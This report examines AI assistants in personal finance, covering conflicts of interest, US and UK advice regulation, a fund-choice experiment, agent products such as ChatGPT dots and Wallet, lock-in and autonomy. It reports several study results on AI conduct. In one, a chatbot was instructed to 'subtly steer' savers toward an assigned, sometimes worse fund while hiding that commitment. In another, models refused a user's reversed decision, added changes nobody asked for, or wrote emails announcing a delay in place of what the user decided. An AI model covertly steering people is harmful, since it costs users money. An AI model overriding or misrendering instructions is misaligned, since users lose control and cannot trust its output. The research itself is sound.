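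Referral income would create a sharper conflict of interest. Many budgeting apps earn a fee when a user signs up for a financial product. OpenAI wrote in May that it was working with Intuit, a financial software company, to let users get a credit card recommendation and apply for the card inside ChatGPT. It did not mention a fee, so referral income is conjecture. But the plan would put the recommendation and the sale in the same conversation, where a fee would distort the advice most.

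For example, suppose someone owes $6,000 on a card at 24% interest and has $6,000 in savings earning 3%, separate from their emergency fund. Paying off the card from savings would leave them about $1,260 a year better off. Replacing the debt with a loan at 14% would save them only $600, but a lender might pay the AI company for the referral. The borrower's interest bill would still fall, and they would probably be grateful for the advice, much as Schwab's clients could be pleased with a portfolio that held too much cash.

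Linked accounts could also make such steering more precise. In the flight-booking experiments, models recommended the more expensive ticket more often to people who seemed well off, based on clues such as their occupation. A finance assistant with linked accounts has data on the user's actual finances, so it doesn't need to rely on such clues.

Anthropic promises no sponsored recommendations and offers no cards, loans or savings accounts of its own. Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, confirms that Claude still had no ads in early December. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is exploring work with licensed professionals and regulated financial firms, without a timetable. If those firms paid Anthropic for each customer Claude referred, that would be hard to reconcile with its promise of no sponsored recommendations.

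An assistant that doesn't belong to a bank can also be more candid about banks. OpenAI lists moving idle cash to a higher-yield account among the topics ChatGPT can help with. Schwab had a reason not to raise this with its clients, as does any bank that profits from low-interest deposits. American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users* notes that the launch could affect banks' relationships with their customers. Such a change might well benefit customers.

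### When an answer counts as regulated advice

In the United States, whether the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers an assistant's financial advice depends partly on the subject. The Act applies to those in the business of advising others about securities, such as shares, bonds and funds, for compensation. It doesn't cover advice on a grocery budget or a plan to pay off a credit card. A recommendation to sell a particular fund is much closer to what the Act covers, and a subscription fee might count as compensation.

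The Investment Advisers Act exempts genuine publications of general and regular circulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied that exemption to investment newsletters, stressing that they did not tailor advice to individual clients. A chatbot that explains index funds to anyone who asks resembles a newsletter, while one that reads a user's holdings and suggests which to sell looks more like an adviser. A court might decide differently, because Congress and the judges were considering publications written for many readers.

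OpenAI states that ChatGPT is not a registered investment adviser and that its answers are for information and planning only. This disclaimer can't settle the company's legal status, which depends on what the company does, and clients cannot sign away the Act's protections. A disclaimer may still help a company in court by making it harder for a user to argue that they reasonably relied on the answer. It probably does less to make users cautious, judging by the weak effect of the warnings about flattery. Anthropic doesn't let Claude see users' holdings, which is a stronger limit than a disclaimer, although users can still type their holdings into a conversation.

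Companies outside the Act still have to obey general consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so it could pursue a company that promised unsponsored recommendations and secretly sold them, whether or not the company's chatbot counted as an adviser. *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Reid, the president of Osaic, a firm that supports human financial advisers, said there was "no way" she would give an "unregulated AI tool" her bank details. "Unregulated" is slightly too strong, given these consumer laws, and her business competes with such tools, but she is right that users aren't owed the duty of loyalty they would get from a registered adviser.

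Ally Invest was a registered adviser, so the SEC's March 2026 action against it does not show how the agency would treat a general chatbot.

Neither company offers bank linking in Britain, but people there can still ask a chatbot about money. An Experian app in ChatGPT also shows them their credit scores, although *ChatGPT users in the UK gain their 1250 Experian credit score* (Rijo, 2026) says the AI model does not see the scores.

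British law depends less than American law on how much the adviser knows about the customer. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 and its orders generally require a business to be authorised before it advises investors on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. Explaining what an index fund is does not normally count as such advice, but recommending a named fund may, even if the recommendation isn't tailored to the person. Authorised firms usually have more freedom, because for most of them only a personal recommendation counts as regulated investment advice. As in the United States, calling a recommendation "information" does not exempt it from the rules.

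A customer who receives unsuitable advice from an authorised British firm can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. Someone who loses money by following a general chatbot usually has no such recourse. In December 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates these firms, finalised rules for a service between general guidance and full advice, in which authorised firms can suggest products to groups of people in similar circumstances. This could give some people who now ask a chatbot a protected alternative.

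### Who asks, and how good the answers are

OpenAI said in May that more than 200 million people a month asked ChatGPT about budgeting, investments and similar matters, perhaps a fifth of its users. Experian says 62% of regular ChatGPT users turn to AI for money goals, according to Rijo. That figure probably covers anyone who has ever done so with any AI, and Experian wants people to use its app.

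There is much less evidence about quality. OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals to build a test of difficult personal finance tasks, with scores that combined experts' grades and a measure of accuracy. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the feature's default model at launch, scored 79 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. Such averages could mean that nearly all the answers had small flaws, or that most were excellent and about a fifth were worthless. The second would be far more dangerous to someone choosing a mortgage. OpenAI also did not report how a human adviser would score on the same tasks.

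Personal context could make some answers worse. Financial memories resemble the user profiles that made models agree too readily in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests. If someone tells ChatGPT they want to keep $20,000 in a current account, it may plan around that wish for years when it should ask whether the money could earn interest elsewhere.

Many people, however, would otherwise have no adviser at all. An adviser who charges 1% of a client's investments earns $50 a year from someone with $5,000, which would not pay for an hour of work. Someone with only card debt has no investments to charge a percentage of. ChatGPT will discuss that debt for free, at any hour and as often as the person likes, and some people will ask it things they would be embarrassed to ask a professional. For them, even the faulty savings plan in OpenAI's announcement could be worth having, since saving $236 a month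 is much better than saving nothing.

Some evidence suggests that the features reach new people. Ehsan reports that, according to Plaid, which earns money from these connections, nearly two-thirds of US users who had linked accounts to AI assistants had never used a personal finance app that ran on Plaid. But both companies released their features to paying subscribers first, so many of these newcomers may have been able to afford a financial adviser.

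Linked accounts could provide much better evidence than expert grades. With users' consent, a company could offer the feature to a random half of those who want it and compare the two groups' overdraft fees, card debt and savings a year later. The comparison would show whether the advice had left people better off, including those who never noticed a mistake in it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced such a trial.

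## An experiment on chatbots that recommend investment funds

Financial advice is hard to grade because cautious and bold savers can sensibly choose different funds. An odd choice therefore does not prove that anyone misled the saver. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by offering people two funds, one of which was worse whatever happened in the market. They then had chatbots and paid humans recommend one fund or the other.

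### A choice with one right answer

Both funds track the same invented share index, so they rise and fall together and differ only in their fees. A saver pays in a fixed amount x in each period. The provider deducts an order fee β from every payment and, at the end, takes a management fee α, which is a percentage of everything in the fund. The saver receives

final value = (x − β)(1 − α) × G,

where G depends only on how the index moved. Since G is the same for both funds, a boom or a crash changes how much the saver gets but not which fund pays more. Economists say that the better fund dominates the other. The saver's appetite for risk is irrelevant, because the dominated fund pays less in every possible outcome.

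Suppose fund A has the lower order fee and fund B has the lower management fee. Fund A pays more when

(x − βA)(1 − αA) > (x − βB)(1 − αB).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in x gives

x(αA − αB) < βB(1 − αB) − βA(1 − αA).

Dividing by αA − αB, which is positive, gives the payment at which the better fund changes:

x* = [βB(1 − αB) − βA(1 − αA)] / (αA − αB).

Fund A is better for payments below x* and fund B is better for payments above it, because a flat fee takes a larger share of a small payment. If A charges $1 and 2%, and B charges $2 and 1%, then x* = (1.98 − 0.98)/0.01 = $100. The table assumes a single payment and an index that does not change, so G is 1.

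| Payment | Value in fund A | Value in fund B | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $48.02 | $47.52 | A |
| $100 | $97.02 | $97.02 | Neither |
| $200 | $195.02 | $196.02 | B |

One shortcut is to express the order fee as a percentage of the payment and add the management fee. At $50, that gives 4% for A and 5% for B. The shortcut finds the right fund here because the order fee multiplied by the management fee is the same for both funds, as it was in the experiment. An honest adviser could explain the shortcut in a sentence or two.

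Fund A charged 2 units of play money per payment and 9% at the end, and fund B charged 6 units and 3%, so fund A was the better choice only for investments below 66.7 units. Participants received 100 units in each of six periods. They decided how much to invest before they saw the exact fees, so the advice could affect only their choice of fund.

### Who gave the advice

The experiment ran online in April and May 2026 with 3,700 people, of whom 2,300 played investors and the rest played advisers or banks. In the four main groups, 300 investors chose without advice, 600 consulted a chatbot introduced only as an AI adviser, 600 consulted the same chatbot introduced as their bank's, and 600 chatted with another participant who played a financial adviser. In a smaller exploratory test, 200 investors chatted with people who listed financial adviser as their job.

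A random draw decided which fund each adviser would promote, so roughly half the investors were advised to choose the better fund and half the worse one. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting. When the adviser was the bank's chatbot, a participant who represented the bank earned the same bonus.

The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers instructed it to "subtly steer" undecided people towards the assigned fund and never to mention that it was committed to one, but they gave it no arguments to use. They also asked the model 1,000 times which fund was better for a randomly drawn payment, without telling it to promote one, and it was right 99% of the time. Bad advice in the experiment therefore came mainly from the instructions, not from poor arithmetic.

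### What people chose

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 63.7% | n/a |
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Paid participant | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

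(People without advice heard no promotion, so their figure appears twice.)

Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Introducing it as a bank's chatbot and telling investors that the bank had an interest in their choice made no detectable difference. Paid participants also influenced investors in both directions, but less than the bank's chatbot did. The share of good choices was 9.9 points lower than with the bank's chatbot when paid participants promoted the better fund, and 13.6 points higher when they promoted the worse one.

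These results imply that a bank whose chatbot promoted the worse fund to four customers in ten could still truthfully report that customers who used it chose slightly better, on average, than those who did not. If a chatbot promotes the better fund in a share q of conversations, the percentage of people who choose well is 34.4 + 52.8q. This exceeds 63.7, the percentage without a chatbot, once q is above about 0.55.

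The averages also combine two groups with very different results. Without advice, 87.7% of people who invested at least 67 units chose the better fund, compared with 28.1% of those who invested less. Random guessing would have produced about 50%, so the people who invested less were probably not guessing. Greubel and colleagues suggest that participants may have followed the familiar rule of choosing the lower management fee, which in this experiment is right for large investments and wrong for small ones. About four in five people without advice did choose the fund with the lower management fee.

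Small investors had the most to gain from good advice. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, 74.4% of them chose it with the neutral version and 85.6% with the bank's version. Among large investors, a neutral chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share who chose the better one to 48.4%. *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), a University of Bayreuth press release, interprets this as evidence that AI can talk financially capable people out of sound decisions. Large investors did score higher on financial literacy. But if many of them had found the right fund through a rule that failed everyone else, the chatbot may have changed more choices that were right by luck than choices based on real understanding.

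### Why the chatbot outsold people

Chatbots were clearly more persuasive than ordinary participants, but the evidence that they were more persuasive than professionals is weak. When professionals promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of investors still chose the better one, compared with 34.8% when chatbots promoted it (both chatbots combined). The professionals' figure comes from only about 100 investors, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

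The transcripts rule out some explanations. Investors sent about as many messages to human advisers as to the chatbot, most often just one. Both kinds of adviser usually made a clear recommendation and cited the fees to support it, the chatbot in 91% of conversations and the humans in 81%. Some human advisers argued that their fund would earn a better return, which was impossible because both funds tracked the same index.

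GPT-5 mini then rated how persuasive each conversation was on a nine-point scale, without being told which advisers were human. The chatbot averaged 6.22 and the humans 4.73. Accounting for these scores shrank the gap in success between chatbot and humans from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, or to 6.3 when the analysis also accounted for features of the language. This suggests that the chatbot was more successful because it argued better. GPT-5 mini was comparing its own writing with people's and may favour its own style, but Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another company, produced similar results, which eases that concern. The experiment still cannot separate the quality of the arguments from the effect of knowing that they came from an AI.

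Earlier work supports this finding. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compete with humans who earned money for persuading people to choose right or wrong quiz answers. The model could be more persuasive than these humans.

But people do not follow AI advice more in every setting. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants found GPT-5.5 far more trustworthy and convincing than a human adviser. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to it, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 without advice, and chance could explain those differences. Neither adviser had instructions to persuade, and when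 they suggested a donation, it averaged about £36 for both. People are also more likely to have settled views about generosity than about order fees.

Customers may also choose a human adviser over the chatbot. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people, in which participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a professional. But when they could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. Banks can also combine the two. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment at a large European savings bank in which a human banker had the final say over an AI's investment advice. Customers followed this advice more than advice from the AI alone. HEC Paris attributes this to the comfort of having a human involved, which would be just as useful to a bank that wanted to sell the worse fund.

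### Human advisers who work on commission

Human advisers sell dominated products outside the laboratory too. For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2013), Anagol, Cole and Sarkar sent trained testers to life insurance agents in India. The testers described needs that usually called for term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Agents earned much more from whole life policies, which combine insurance with saving. A term policy plus a savings account could provide over six times as much value as a whole life policy. Agents still recommended the dominated products 60% to 90% of the time, depending on the experiment.

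The agents also tended to agree with what customers already believed, even when the more suitable policy would have paid a higher commission. Contradicting a customer can lose the sale, so agents have a reason to flatter customers regardless of commission. They gave worse advice to testers who seemed to know little about insurance. Competition improved the advice in one situation. When a tester needed term insurance but leaned towards whole life, agents were more likely to include term insurance in their advice if the tester had already spoken to another agent.

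*Brokers versus Retail Investors* (Egan, 2019) found that cheap and expensive versions of otherwise identical bonds were on sale at the same time in the United States. Customers often bought the expensive version, which typically earned brokers twice the fee. A chatbot that promotes a fund clearly worse than an available alternative would be continuing an old sales practice, but one chatbot can give the same bad advice to millions of people.

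### Why disclosure did so little

The bank's disclosure may have helped slightly without the experiment detecting it. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, good choices were 0.8 points more common in the bank version, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Even the largest improvement in that range would leave most of the damage. The bank version also changed two things at once, and their effects could have cancelled out. Hearing that a bank had an interest may have made investors warier, while the bank's name may have made the advice seem more expert.

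The disclosure was also vague. Investors learned that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not how large it was or which fund triggered it, so they could not tell which recommendation to distrust. The chatbot was instructed to tell anyone who asked that it had no information about the exact amount or structure of the payment.

Warnings more specific than the "Sponsored" labels on e-books can work better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested disclosures that expose the manipulative tactics an AI is using. They significantly reduced how far people's beliefs shifted, and lowered their intention to rely on the advice by about half a standard deviation, though people may still follow advice they intend to ignore.

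With human advisers, disclosure can even backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) examines advisers who gained when the people they advised overestimated a value, such as that of the coins in a jar. Advisers exaggerated more after disclosing this interest, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. Their listeners did not discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes a choice between two prize draws, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. When advisers with a stake in the worse draw recommended it, 52% of people complied if the adviser did not disclose the stake, and 81% complied if the adviser did. After disclosure, people trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable refusing it, because a refusal would imply that the adviser was corrupt.

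That discomfort is probably weaker with a chatbot, since few people worry about insulting software. A chatbot also has no conscience that a disclosure could ease, but the company that writes its instructions could make the sales pitch stronger once customers have been warned.

A disclosure rule can also lead sellers to recommend products it doesn't cover. In July 2010 India's insurance regulator made agents disclose their commissions on one type of policy, which invested customers' savings in shares. Anagol and colleagues found that agents became about 20 percentage points less likely to recommend it. They mostly switched to whole life policies, whose high commissions they still didn't have to disclose, and recommended term insurance no more often than before.

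### What the researchers want regulators to do

Greubel and colleagues conclude that regulators should examine the goals set in a chatbot's instructions, because customers cannot be expected to protect themselves by being sceptical. The EU's AI Act generally requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but not whose interests it serves. But under MiFID II, an EU financial directive, a chatbot that uses a customer's circumstances to recommend a particular fund would generally be giving investment advice, so the firm would have to act in that customer's best interests. The directive also bars firms from rewarding staff for recommending one product when another would suit the client better. The researchers want regulators to confirm that a similar limit applies when firms program a chatbot to favour a product.

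US brokers cannot meet their main conduct rule, Regulation Best Interest, through disclosure alone. The SEC has said that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products would not be in a customer's best interest, and the funds in the experiment fit that description almost exactly.

The researchers also propose a simple check for dominated products. If another available product offers the same benefits and never pays less, the firm should not recommend the worse one unless it documents a reason specific to the client. The check would be cheap and hard to argue with, but few real choices are so clear. For example, it would probably have missed Schwab's cash-heavy portfolios, which were not worse in every outcome because cash does better than shares in a crash.

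Customer ratings could help a firm decide which advice to review, but they are only a weak indicator of bad advice. On a five-point scale, people rated the neutral chatbot's advice 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one, so most of the people it misled seem to have been reasonably content.

Some countries have tried to remove the motive. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) notes that Britain and the Netherlands have banned commissions for some types of financial adviser. Such a ban would not by itself stop a bank's chatbot from promoting the bank's own funds, since the bank would earn the fees directly.

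### How far the results apply to real savings

The participants had very little to lose. At the experiment's exchange rate and average growth, choosing the wrong fund cost an investor at most about 9 pence, and about 6 pence for someone who invested everything. Few people would spend long checking advice to save that much. For someone who would have ended up with $100,000 in the right fund, the same mistake would cost about $2,200, which might prompt more care. But disclosure may not work even when the sums are larger. Anagol and colleagues cite an insurance experiment by De Meza and colleagues in which the stakes were large and disclosure did not change what buyers did.

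The funds were also imaginary, so nobody could look up reviews or ask a friend who owned one. All the AI advice came from one model, GPT-5 mini, which was limited to three short sentences at a time. A stronger model might persuade more people, or it might refuse to mislead them, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when a prompt encouraged it to promote payday loans. The researchers also told GPT-5 mini in its instructions that it was taking part in an economics experiment, which may have made it more likely to steer people than it would be with a bank's real customers.

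Each investor made one decision and never dealt with the adviser again, so no adviser could gain or lose a reputation. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review experiments in which disclosure worked better when people received feedback and advisers had reputations to protect. They doubt that this applies to ordinary life, because the feedback in those experiments made it unrealistically obvious who had lied. A saver would learn little from experience here too, because both the better and the worse fund rise and fall with the index.

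A journalist or regulator could quickly compare the two funds, so a well-known bank has more to fear from exposure than an anonymous participant had. Savers could also ask a second assistant that hasn't been told what to sell, since GPT-5 mini nearly always found the better fund without such instructions. However, Loewenstein and colleagues found that people discounted biased advice properly only when they received biased and unbiased advice at the same time, knew which was which, and could see that the biased advice was slanted.

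## Assistants that keep the calendar and spend the money

In the fund experiment, savers heard a recommendation and then chose for themselves. Some newer assistants also carry out the choice. They read people's email and calendars and book appointments, and ChatGPT's agents have been able to make payments since November 2026. These assistants depend less on persuasion because the user has already agreed to let them act.

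### ChatGPT's dots

OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September 2026. A dot is an AI agent, a system that works through tasks with little supervision. It has its own computer in the cloud, so it keeps working when the user closes the app. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and budgeting among its uses. Altman compared using a dot to delegating work to a chief of staff.

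Users first connect apps, set goals and define what the dot may do on its own. They can also write standing preferences, which OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) calls Custom Rules. After that, the dot finds much of its own work. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of "proactive research", in which a dot reads the connected apps, without changing anything in them, to look for ways to help. When one early tester forgot to invoice a publication, his dot found the omission, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved.

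OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot finding that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request if the user agrees. Hardly anyone keeps checking the price of a television they already own, so most people would miss the refund without this help.

Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that users can see what a dot is working on, what it is monitoring and what it has finished, and can remove tasks. Until December, people with personal accounts needed the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, to use Dots. Dots now come with the $20 Plus plan.

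### Paying with ChatGPT Wallet

ChatGPT can read linked bank accounts but cannot move money out of them. Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, uses payment cards instead. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, the user first saves a card. Before the agent buys anything, ChatGPT shows the user the order, the price and the card to be charged, and they approve the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The payment network issues a token that stands in for the card, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real number. Each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed. Wallet began with Pro subscribers in the United States and reached Plus subscribers there in December.

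This protects well against an agent buying something its user never wanted. It protects less against a poor choice, because the user approves the item the dot found, not the search that led to it. If a dot proposes an $80 kettle when an equally good one costs $60, the total on the screen is correct, and the user would discover the problem only by repeating the search they had delegated to save effort.

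OpenAI has little reason to exploit this at present. It takes no cut of purchases "for now", as Constantin reports from CNBC, and the plans that include Wallet carry no ads, so it would gain almost nothing by steering a purchase. That could change quickly if it started charging commission. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) quotes Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's payments products, describing an aim for Wallet that suits sellers as much as shoppers. When someone finds a thing they are excited to buy, she said, "we want to be able to get them through to that endpoint".

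OpenAI also expects people to stop approving each purchase. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes its plan for users to "delegate purchases entirely" by setting spending limits, categories or time periods in advance. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) had described similar controls in June. A spending limit caps the loss from one bad purchase but doesn't prevent small, steady overpayment. Suppose a user allows $400 a month for household goods, and the agent spends $315 on things it could have bought for $300. The user loses $180 a year without coming near the limit.

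Some companies refuse to deal with agents. Amazon blocks them from buying on its site, United Airlines has said it will stop them from booking tickets, and Schwab and JPMorgan also block them. These companies may have sound worries about fraud, but agents also make it easier for customers to compare sellers, which not every seller wants. An agent may therefore end up choosing only among the sellers that allow it, a bias that no sponsor has paid for and that the user may not notice.

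### Gemini's agent and its morning briefing

Google announced a similar agent, Gemini Spark, in May 2026. Google's *Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments* says that users choose whether to turn Spark on and which apps it connects to, and can give it recurring tasks. It then works in the background, and Google designed it to ask before "high-stakes actions" such as spending money or sending emails. Android Authority reported examples such as watching a school's emails for deadlines and searching card statements for forgotten subscriptions.

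An assistant that asks before "high-stakes" actions still makes many decisions without asking. It asks before sending an email, but not when deciding which school emails contain a deadline. If it overlooks one, a parent who has stopped reading those emails will learn of the deadline only after it has passed.

Gemini's Daily Brief makes only decisions of that sort. According to Android Central's *Google's new Gemini features will take all the annoying busywork*, it orders a person's messages and tasks according to their goals and suggests what to do next, and users can improve it with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The April 2025 ChatGPT update showed that such ratings can teach a system to please people. Another weakness here is that users can't rate an email the briefing left out.

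The Next Web's *Gemini gets a morning routine, a new look, and an AI agent* calls these features a bet on keeping Gemini's 900 million monthly users coming back. In September, Google opened the briefing to Americans without a subscription (Gangwar, 2026, *Google finally brings Gemini Daily Brief to free users*). A free morning briefing gets users to open Gemini every day, even when they have no question to ask.

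### How people come to rely on an agent

Defaults account for some of this reliance. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among people hired in the year before, who had to sign up. Many of the new employees also kept the low contribution rate and cautious fund the company had picked. The default helped people who wanted a pension but had not got round to signing up, and it left some of them with a contribution they would not have chosen. OpenAI has made dots available by default on its Enterprise plan, so many employees will come across one without looking for it.

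Saved preferences work similarly. Once a card and a delivery address are saved, the user can approve the next purchase with a fingerprint and very little thought. People will probably read their fiftieth approval screen less carefully than their first, especially if the first 49 purchases were fine.

Keverenge points out that Meta's agent, Muse, can watch eBay listings and flag missed emails for free where it is available. She still thinks ChatGPT Plus makes sense for people who already do much of their work in ChatGPT, because a dot can use what it remembers about that work and they don't have to brief a separate app. Her advice is sensible, but it also implies that a company can charge $20 a month when a rival is free, partly because its product remembers information that customers supplied.

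### When moving costs more than it gains

Suppose a rival assistant would be worth $4 a month more to a user than their current one. Switching would gain them $48 over a year. If they would pay $60 to avoid the trouble of switching, they stay, which is the better choice over that year. They would have to keep the new assistant for more than 15 months to come out ahead.

The company can give this user a service worth up to $5 a month less than its rival's and still keep them, since 12 × $5 is $60. If switching becomes more trouble with use, that margin grows too. The table values the trouble of switching at $12 to start with, plus $4 for every month of accumulated memories, rules and connected accounts.

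| Months of use | Trouble of moving | Gain from the rival over the next year | Better choice for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12 | $48 | Move |
| 6 | $36 | $48 | Move |
| 12 | $60 | $48 | Stay |
| 24 | $108 | $48 | Stay |

This user would switch to the rival at any time in the first nine months but not later, even though the rival is better by the same amount in every row.

A rival can respond by paying people to switch. The shortfall after 12 months is only $12, so one free month of a $20 plan would cover it. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) describes markets in which companies offer new customers bargains and charge them more once they are settled. Customers who are stuck may therefore have been compensated in advance for some of their losses, though that is little comfort if their needs have since changed.

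The $60 may also be too low. *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (Handel, 2013) found that employees at a large American firm behaved as if changing health plans cost them about $2,000. The effort of filling in a form cannot explain a figure that large. Much of it probably reflects people who never looked at the alternatives, and an assistant that handles tasks without involving its user gives them few occasions to look.

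### What memory tools carry across

AI companies have made part of the move easier. ChatGPT users can download their past conversations. Anthropic and Google have released tools for importing memories from another assistant. The user pastes a prepared request into the old assistant, which writes out what it has stored about them, and then pastes the answer into the new one. Google's tool also accepts a file of old chats. Anthropic lets people take Claude's memories elsewhere by the same copy-and-paste method. It has called importing experimental and warned that Claude may not absorb everything.

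These tools transfer text about a person, such as their diet, job and current projects. An agent's user would still have to reconnect their apps, add their card, write their rules again and restart whatever the old agent was monitoring. Passwords kept with an independent service such as 1Password, which dots can use, stay available whichever agent the user switches to. The exported summary is also only as complete as the old assistant makes it, and a user who has forgotten something they told it two years ago can't notice if it is missing.

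European law gives people a right to receive the personal data they have provided to a company in a form that another company can read. Regulators' guidance extends this right to data collected by observing a person's activity, but not to what the company infers from that data. A calendar entry is therefore covered, but an assistant's conclusion that its user is short-tempered in the morning may not be. Such conclusions make an assistant seem to understand its user, so they may be harder to replace than the calendar itself.

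If import tools halve the trouble of switching, from $60 to $30, the user in the example switches. Every company has a reason to make importing easy, because it brings in customers, but much less reason to make exporting thorough.

### Delegating and remaining in charge

OpenAI advertises dots as giving people more time and attention for the things they care about, and the argument is a good one. Few parents find it meaningful to check a school newsletter against a calendar on Sunday evening. If an agent does that job adequately, they can spend the evening with their children or sleep.

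Philosophers have mostly accepted that a person can hand over control and remain autonomous. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), treats autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and, on that basis, accept or change them. He uses the example of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders so that he could survive sailing past the Sirens. A person who tells an agent to refuse any takeaway order after ten at night does the same on a smaller scale.

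But Odysseus knew exactly what he had arranged, and the arrangement ended when his ship was out of earshot of the Sirens. With an assistant, a user may be unable to understand why it made a choice, revise what it has inferred about them, or end the arrangement without serious hardship. It is then hard to say that the user is still directing the assistant, even if they freely chose to start using it. Dots do fairly well on part of this because users can inspect and delete tasks, but a list of tasks doesn't explain why one flat appeared on the shortlist and another did not.

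Whether any of this amounts to manipulation depends on the definition. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. By that definition, most of what keeps people with an agent, such as a saved card, is not manipulation because it is not hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), Klenk argues that influence can be manipulative without being hidden, if the person exerting it is careless about whether it gives the other person good reasons. By his definition, a briefing designed only to bring users back each morning would be manipulative even if the company disclosed that aim. Klenk's definition seems more useful for these products because so little about them is secret.

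Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company uses in training to describe how the assistant should behave, says that Claude should not try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. It says that relying on Claude can be fine, depending on what the person intends and whether they would endorse the reliance on reflection. For example, not everyone who asks for code wants to learn programming.

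This standard sorts many everyday cases well. Most people would be happy to stop searching for a time when six colleagues are free, but fewer would be happy if an agent settled their scheduling conflicts for a year and they saw the friends who reply quickly but lost touch with the others.

Asking people whether they endorse relying on an assistant is less useful once the arrangement has changed them. Someone whose agent has run the household budget for five years may sincerely endorse that, partly because they no longer feel able to do it themselves. It would be fairer to ask them before they start, and again after a month without the agent. Anthropic's constitution guides how Claude behaves in a conversation, but it doesn't settle what Anthropic charges or how it designs the product around Claude.

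### Assistants that hold people to their past

In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) examined how assistants respond when a user's instruction contradicts what they remember about the user. The assistants gave too much weight to what the user had said before. Yang contrasts this with sycophancy, in which an assistant gives too much weight to what the user says now.

In the main test, six models each talked for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex, four months earlier. The executive defended the decision throughout in some versions and wavered or came to regret it in others. He then reversed himself and asked for a letter acting on the reversal, such as an offer to reinstate Alex. In a second test, a founder spent ten rounds working through worries about taking a company public, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the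 board.

| Model | Wrote the letter about Alex | Letters with changes nobody asked for | Wrote the board email as instructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 of 26 | 0 of 15 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 of 34 | 7 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 of 44 | 1 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 of 44 | 1 of 15 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board email) | 45 of 45 | 9 of 45 | 0 of 15 |

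Claude usually held the letter back until the executive explained what had changed, while Kimi tended to refuse outright. DeepSeek nearly always produced a letter but often added an apology or self-blame. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests about Alex with no conversation history, they wrote all 130 letters, so the history caused the resistance.

The board email is the more worrying result, because a busy founder could easily send one that was wrong. The founder had decided against going public, but in 36 of the 90 runs the model wrote an email that looked right and announced a pause or a delay instead. GPT-5.4 did this in 13 of its 15 attempts.

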